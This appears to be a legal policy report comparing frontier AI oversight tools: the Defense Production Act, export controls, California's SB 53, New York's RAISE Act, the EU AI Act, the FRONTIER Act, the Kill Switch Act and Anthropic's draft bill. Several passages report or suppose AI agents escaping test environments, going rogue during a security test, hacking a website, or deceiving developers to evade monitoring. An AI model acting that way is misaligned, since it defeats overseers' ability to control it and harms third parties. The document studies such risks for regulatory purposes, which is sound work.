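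The Commerce Department announced that by 29 January 2024 it had begun requiring reports, particularly of safety test results. It did not publish the reports or name the companies that sent them, so outsiders cannot tell whether officials acted on them. In September 2024 the department proposed a regulation requiring quarterly reports, but it had not finalized the regulation when President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025. No court had ruled on the reporting duty by then. Because the duty depended on a presidential order, a new president could end it on his first day without asking Congress.

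Congress last renewed the Act in 2019 and set most of its powers, including section 705, to expire in September 2025. A permanent reporting system could not safely rely on a power that Congress must keep renewing. Hegseth nevertheless treated the Act as available when he threatened to use it in February 2026.

The more natural basis for Hegseth's threat was the Act's power to make companies accept government orders and fill them first. During the Covid-19 pandemic, the Trump and Biden administrations used that power to get masks, ventilators and vaccine supplies from companies that already made them or could start doing so. Hegseth, by contrast, wanted Anthropic to supply Claude on terms it had refused to offer anyone. The Commerce Department's regulations generally let a supplier reject a priority order from a buyer who won't meet its regular terms of sale, and Anthropic would have had a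 good argument that its limits on use were such terms. Hegseth did not carry out his threat to use the Act, and the question remains open. Lin noted that his two threats contradicted each other, because using the Act would have meant treating Anthropic as essential to national security, while the designation treated it as a danger.

### The 2024 survey of existing powers

The Institute for Law & AI survey, which concluded that existing legal authority does not allow full oversight, ranked powers by how useful and realistic they would be. It placed the Defense Production Act first and export controls second among the five it considered most promising. It ranked a wartime power over communications, reviews of foreign investment, the Atomic Energy Act, copyright and antitrust law, and statutes on biological and chemical weapons lower. It also roughly estimated how likely the government was to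 use each power.

The survey correctly predicted that export controls would be used in new ways related to oversight "in the near future". The Commerce Department did so in January 2025, when it added model weights to the control list, and again with the June 2026 order. The survey also noted the exemption for published software, which still limits the use of export rules against open-weight models. It suggested that voluntary agreements under the Defense Production Act, which protect companies from antitrust suits, could support an informal version of licensing. The government's voluntary reviews of new models in 2026 come close to that idea, but they involve government testing rather than an agreement among companies.

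Other parts of the survey are out of date. The reporting rule that helped put the Defense Production Act first in its ranking no longer exists. The Supreme Court's tariff decision has ruled out charges on foreign trade under the emergency powers law, which the survey also described as promising. The survey described it as unlikely that the government would use the Defense Production Act to license AI, because recent administrations had hesitated to use the act's full scope. Hegseth was much less hesitant, but he wanted to remove a developer's restriction rather than add one. The ranking includes neither supply-chain law, though the Pentagon has used them to put more pressure on a frontier developer than the reporting rule did.

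The survey does not estimate whether a court would uphold any particular use, because too much depends on the details. That caution was sensible, since in the Anthropic cases a judge in San Francisco and a majority in Washington disagreed about both the government's motives and the process it owed the company.

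## New frontier AI statutes, and the argument over whether they are needed

Legislators have begun to write the new laws that the Institute for Law & AI thought were needed for full oversight. California, New York and the European Union now have statutes for the most capable models. Congress has several bills but has passed none.

### What the new statutes require

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53, the nation's first frontier AI safety law, on 29 September 2025, according to Goodwin's *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk* (2025). A year earlier he had vetoed SB 1047, a stricter bill that would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm. SB 53 requires large developers to publish their safety rules and follow them, but it does not prohibit such releases or give the state power to stop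 them.

SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act all identify frontier models mainly by the number of calculations used to train them. Ten thousand chips, each performing 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, would reach the American threshold in about 116 days and the European one in about 12.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU AI Act, models with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training threshold | More than 10²⁶ operations | More than 10²⁶ operations | More than 10²⁵ operations, or designation by the European Commission |
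| Company size for the fullest duties | Over $500 million in annual revenue | Over $500 million in annual revenue | None |
| Around release | Publish a report on the model's abilities and risks | Publish a similar report | Notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold, test the model and reduce its risks |
| Incident reports | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | Within 72 hours | "Without undue delay" |
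| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Enforcer | State attorney general | State attorney general | European Commission |
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 2 August 2025, with fines possible from 2 August 2026 |

Under SB 53, a large developer must publish a "frontier AI framework" that explains how it assesses catastrophic risk, protects its model weights and decides whether to release a model. Catastrophic risk means, roughly, a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Incident reports go to the state's Office of Emergency Services, according to an analysis by the California Legislature (2025). The law also protects employees who report dangers.

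These duties close a gap in consumer protection law, which let large developers reduce their legal risk by promising nothing about safety. SB 53 requires them to make safety promises and penalises them if they break those promises.

But developers still write their own promises. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that the company's framework required for models with strong hacking abilities. OpenAI answered that the safeguards applied only to models that could also work on their own for long periods. A prosecutor would struggle to win a case over an ambiguous rule that the defendant wrote. California's attorney general does not appear to have brought any case under SB 53 by early December.

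The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have prohibited releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on the understanding that legislators would amend it. The amendments of early 2026 removed the prohibition and brought the law close to California's, but New York kept a shorter deadline for incident reports than California and created an office in its financial regulator to oversee large developers.

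The European Commission has much more power than either state. It can demand documents, evaluate models itself, and order developers to restrict, withdraw or recall them. It has been able to use these powers only since August 2026, and it does not appear to have fined anyone under them. Developers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Most of the largest American developers have signed a voluntary code of practice that commits them to sending the Commission a safety report before they release a model, though Meta refused to sign.

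The penalties also differ. A developer with a worldwide turnover of €20 billion could face a fine of up to €600 million in Europe, compared with $1 million in California.

### The FRONTIER Act

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. The draft covered topics from workforce training to international standards, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. In July they introduced a narrower bill on frontier models, the FRONTIER Act.

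Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) sets out duties that increase with a developer's size. Anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations would have to publish a report on it by its release and report critical safety incidents. Developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would also need an annual audit and a framework that met federal minimum standards. The largest, with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending, would have to hire a federally licensed verification organisation, which could inspect unredacted records at any time.

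The verifier would judge whether a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk. As with the unfairness test in consumer protection law, a very popular model could pass despite a substantial risk.

A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Commerce Secretary, who could suspend the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would lapse after 45 days. A final order would lapse after 90 days unless the Secretary made a fresh finding. The Secretary would have to state the reasons for each order and the conditions for lifting it. The developer could request a hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could also go to court.

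The June export order against Anthropic lasted 18 days, so a provisional order could have covered the whole period. But the Secretary, Howard Lutnick, would have had to explain the order and find a risk of mass casualties or a billion dollars in damage. That would have been difficult if the reported flaws were as minor as Anthropic said.

Two posts on the forum LessWrong identify weaknesses in the bill. *Congress moves at tech pace* objects that the sponsors dropped the June draft's whistleblower protection, so an employee could be fired for telling the government about a danger. According to *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, the June draft authorised $100 million a year for three years and higher pay for technical experts, while the July bill gives the new office neither. An office without specialists would struggle to license verifiers, let alone check their work.

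The bill has three Republican and three Democratic sponsors. It went to committee on 23 July, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists it as pending there. House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). On 19 November Trahan released a summary of an updated version, with the full text to follow, according to Targeted News Service. The current Congress ends on 3 January, so the sponsors will almost certainly have to reintroduce the bill. Smith thinks the Democrats' gains in the November midterms could help bring a federal standard but won't end the patchwork of state laws (Smith, 2026, *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*).

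### The Kill Switch Act and Anthropic's draft

Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July. The bill would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut them down, according to Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026). The Homeland Security Secretary could order developers to take any of these steps after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence.

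*AI 'kill switch' bill floated by US House lawmakers* (Rozen, 2026) reports that the bill covers a "loss-of-control scenario", in which a model takes a risky action its developer did not intend. The sponsors announced it days after OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had gone rogue during a security test. No committee appears to have voted on the bill.

Anthropic's draft AI safety bill has no sponsor. *Politico* published the confidential draft on 16 October, after the company had circulated it in Congress. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, describes its terms. To block a model, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court that the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a bioweapon, a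 cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. No other federal agency could suspend a model.

Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argues that Anthropic's draft bill would make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is today. A court deciding whether to block a model would have to consider the harm that blocking it would do to the developer, users and the public, but Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode points out that the draft does not tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available. Evaluators could certify themselves, and Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI expects them to compete by offering the cheapest and least demanding audits. Hashim considers the draft better than the FRONTIER Act on company security, containment failures and automated AI research.

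The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic fears enforcement against itself more than a government that can't enforce rules on everyone. Its fear of being targeted is reasonable after the export order and the Pentagon's designation, and a neutral judge is a sensible protection against officials with a grudge. But the FRONTIER Act offers much of the same protection while letting the Secretary act first and defend the order soon afterwards.

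Anthony Cimino, who runs Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that the draft left out some ideas the company wanted in law because they were too new to put into legislative language. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, answers that a company circulating a bill is telling legislators what it would accept. Cimino also promised to revise the wording on state laws, which he called "not precise enough".

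### Attempts to override state law

Federal politicians have tried several times to override, or pre-empt, state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a proposed ten-year freeze on such laws from a budget bill. Republicans tried again that November, according to Quinlan's *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (2025). In December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal money from states that kept them. Six months later, states were increasingly passing such laws anyway, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026).

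The privacy group EPIC has opposed every federal move of this kind since December 2025, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). It argues that neither a president nor an agency can erase a state's AI laws. Its claim about the President is well supported, because the Constitution gives priority to federal law and an executive order alone cannot repeal a state statute. Agencies can sometimes override state law, but only within powers that Congress has given them.

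Congress could pass a frontier AI statute, but would probably demand something in return. The June draft would have pre-empted state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project told the Washington Examiner that the draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling" (*The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*).

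The FRONTIER Act would override less state law. It would bar states from imposing their own transparency, audit and incident-reporting rules on frontier developers, which would displace SB 53, the RAISE Act and a similar Illinois measure, SB 315. Generally applicable laws and laws that protect children would survive. Nat Purser of AVERI, a group that works on AI auditing, praised the "narrower preemption and strong auditing provisions" in a statement published by Capitol Releases.

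Purser objected to Anthropic's draft because it would displace state laws without letting the Commerce Department ever set standards for evaluators or for safe models. The draft would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model over catastrophic risk.

### The case for existing law

Supporters of existing law point out that regulators can use it today. In 2023 Federal Trade Commission chair Lina Khan said there was "no AI exemption to the laws on the books", and the Rite Aid case later that year supported her claim. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, but developers will not have to comply until 18 months later.

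The British government made a related argument in a 2023 white paper, which chose to rely on existing regulators because they understood the settings in which people use AI. A medical regulator, for example, knows more about the dangers of a wrong diagnosis than a new AI office would. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, has argued that courts, consumer protection law and sector regulators can handle most AI harms without a new licensing body.

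Newsom gave a version of the third argument when he vetoed SB 1047. He objected that the bill covered models based on their size and cost, whether or not anyone used them in a high-risk setting. Judge Frank Easterbrook made a similar case about the internet in 1996, arguing that general rules of property and contract would serve it better than a separate law of cyberspace.

New rules can also become outdated quickly. If developers learn to train equally dangerous models with a tenth of the computing power, a threshold of 10²⁶ operations will not cover them. The European Commission can adjust its threshold and designate individual models below it. The FRONTIER Act would let officials raise the thresholds but, according to Trahan's summary, not lower them. Raising them would spare small developers as computing gets cheaper, but it would not help regulators cover a small, dangerous model.

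These arguments are convincing for familiar harms such as fraud, discrimination or a faulty medical device, where a regulator already exists and the victims are easy to identify, but much less so for a model that could help someone build a bioweapon. No sector regulator is responsible for that risk as a whole, and acting only after the harm occurred would be too late.

### The case for new statutes

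Supporters of new law argue that older powers usually apply too late, as they did with Rite Aid's cameras. Erin Houchin, a Republican sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, said in a release from Rep. Lori Trahan that an AI system's escape from its testing environment "shouldn't stay behind closed doors". Older law had no general requirement to report such an escape.

The Center for American Progress objects to the secrecy of the current system, in which an order can bind one company without a published standard. A statute can state the standard in advance and give everyone the same access to judicial review, while the administration's voluntary framework for testing new models does neither.

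Older powers also depend heavily on who holds office, as the reversals over Rytr and the federal reporting duty showed. A statute is harder to undo, but its enforcement still depends on officials. Only the attorney general can enforce SB 53, and the same arrangement left Texas's biometric law almost unused for years. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Secretary would appoint the official in charge of licensing verifiers, though state attorneys general could also bring penalty cases.

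A badly drafted statute can also take away useful powers. The FRONTIER Act would make its emergency orders the only way federal officials could restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. Officials could still claim to be acting for another reason, such as keeping technology from a foreign military, and a court would have to decide whether that was a pretext.

### A model used only inside its developer's company

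Suppose a developer trains a powerful model and uses it only for its own research. The Federal Trade Commission could act if the developer misled customers or the model harmed outsiders. The deemed-export rule could keep foreign employees away from the weights, but American staff could still use them. If an agent broke into another company's computers, federal hacking law might apply, but it generally covers intentional intrusions, and a developer that had lost control of a test would deny intent. Biden's reporting order under the Defense Production Act applied to unreleased models until Trump revoked it.

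SB 53 requires large developers to send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. The public does not see these summaries, and the office cannot order a developer to stop that use.

The law defines reportable incidents narrowly. Theft of model weights or a loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model that deceives its developer to evade monitoring also counts, if that reveals a materially greater catastrophic risk. If an agent escaped a test and hacked a website without hurting anyone or deceiving its developer, the developer might not have to include it in any report to California. Trahan's summary of the FRONTIER Act lists weight theft and loss of control without requiring an injury.

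The EU AI Act mostly does not regulate internal use. Its duties apply to models that a developer places on the European market, and its preamble excludes purely internal processes that are not essential to providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. A developer that used a model internally for months before selling it would find it harder to rely on that exclusion.

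Revenue thresholds create another gap. A laboratory that had raised billions from investors but sold nothing would not count as a large developer under SB 53, the RAISE Act or the FRONTIER Act, however dangerous its model, so it would not have to report on internal risks. The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders would still cover it, because they apply to every frontier developer and expressly include internal use. Of the current American laws and bills, that power would do the most to restrain a model that is never released.

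### A model whose weights anyone can download

Older powers are weakest once a developer has published its weights. Export rules generally exempt published software, so the Commerce Department would have to act before publication. Even then, the developer could argue that posting the weights counts as publication and raise a free-speech defence. In the 1990s the mathematician Daniel Bernstein challenged export controls on encryption software, and in 1999 a federal appeals panel held that the rules on source code were an unconstitutional restraint on speech. The court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, and the government then relaxed its rules. Bernstein's argument would be harder to apply to model weights, which people cannot read the way they read source code.

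The Federal Trade Commission could pursue a developer that falsely claimed nobody could remove its model's safeguards, but it could not recover copies of the model that people already had. Criminal law would apply to a person once they had used a copy for an attack.

The new statutes do more before a model is released. SB 53 treats making a model available for others to copy as deployment, so a developer must publish its report by the time it posts the weights, and a large developer must follow its framework. The EU exempts many open models from some paperwork, but not those with systemic risk, whose developers must still test them and reduce the risks. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary could forbid a release that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. This power would be far more useful before publication than after.

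The Kill Switch Act is a poor fit for openly released models because a developer cannot shut down a copy on someone else's computer. A strict duty to keep that ability would in effect ban open release of the models it covered. SB 1047 avoided this problem by limiting its shutdown duty to copies that the developer controlled. Open release stayed legal, but the duty did not cover the copies most likely to cause trouble.

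People who modify a downloaded model are hard to regulate too. Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who alters a general-purpose model normally takes on a developer's duties only if the changes use more than a third of the original training compute. For a model trained with 10²⁶ operations, the threshold is about 3 × 10²⁵. Removing safeguards takes a tiny fraction of that, so the person who makes the model dangerous usually takes on none of those duties.

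A foreign laboratory can also publish weights without having staff, assets or paying customers where people download them. The EU requires foreign developers to appoint a representative in Europe, but Clearview ignored the same requirement under data protection law. Regulators would have more success with the cloud companies and websites that host the model, but SB 53 does not impose its duties on them.
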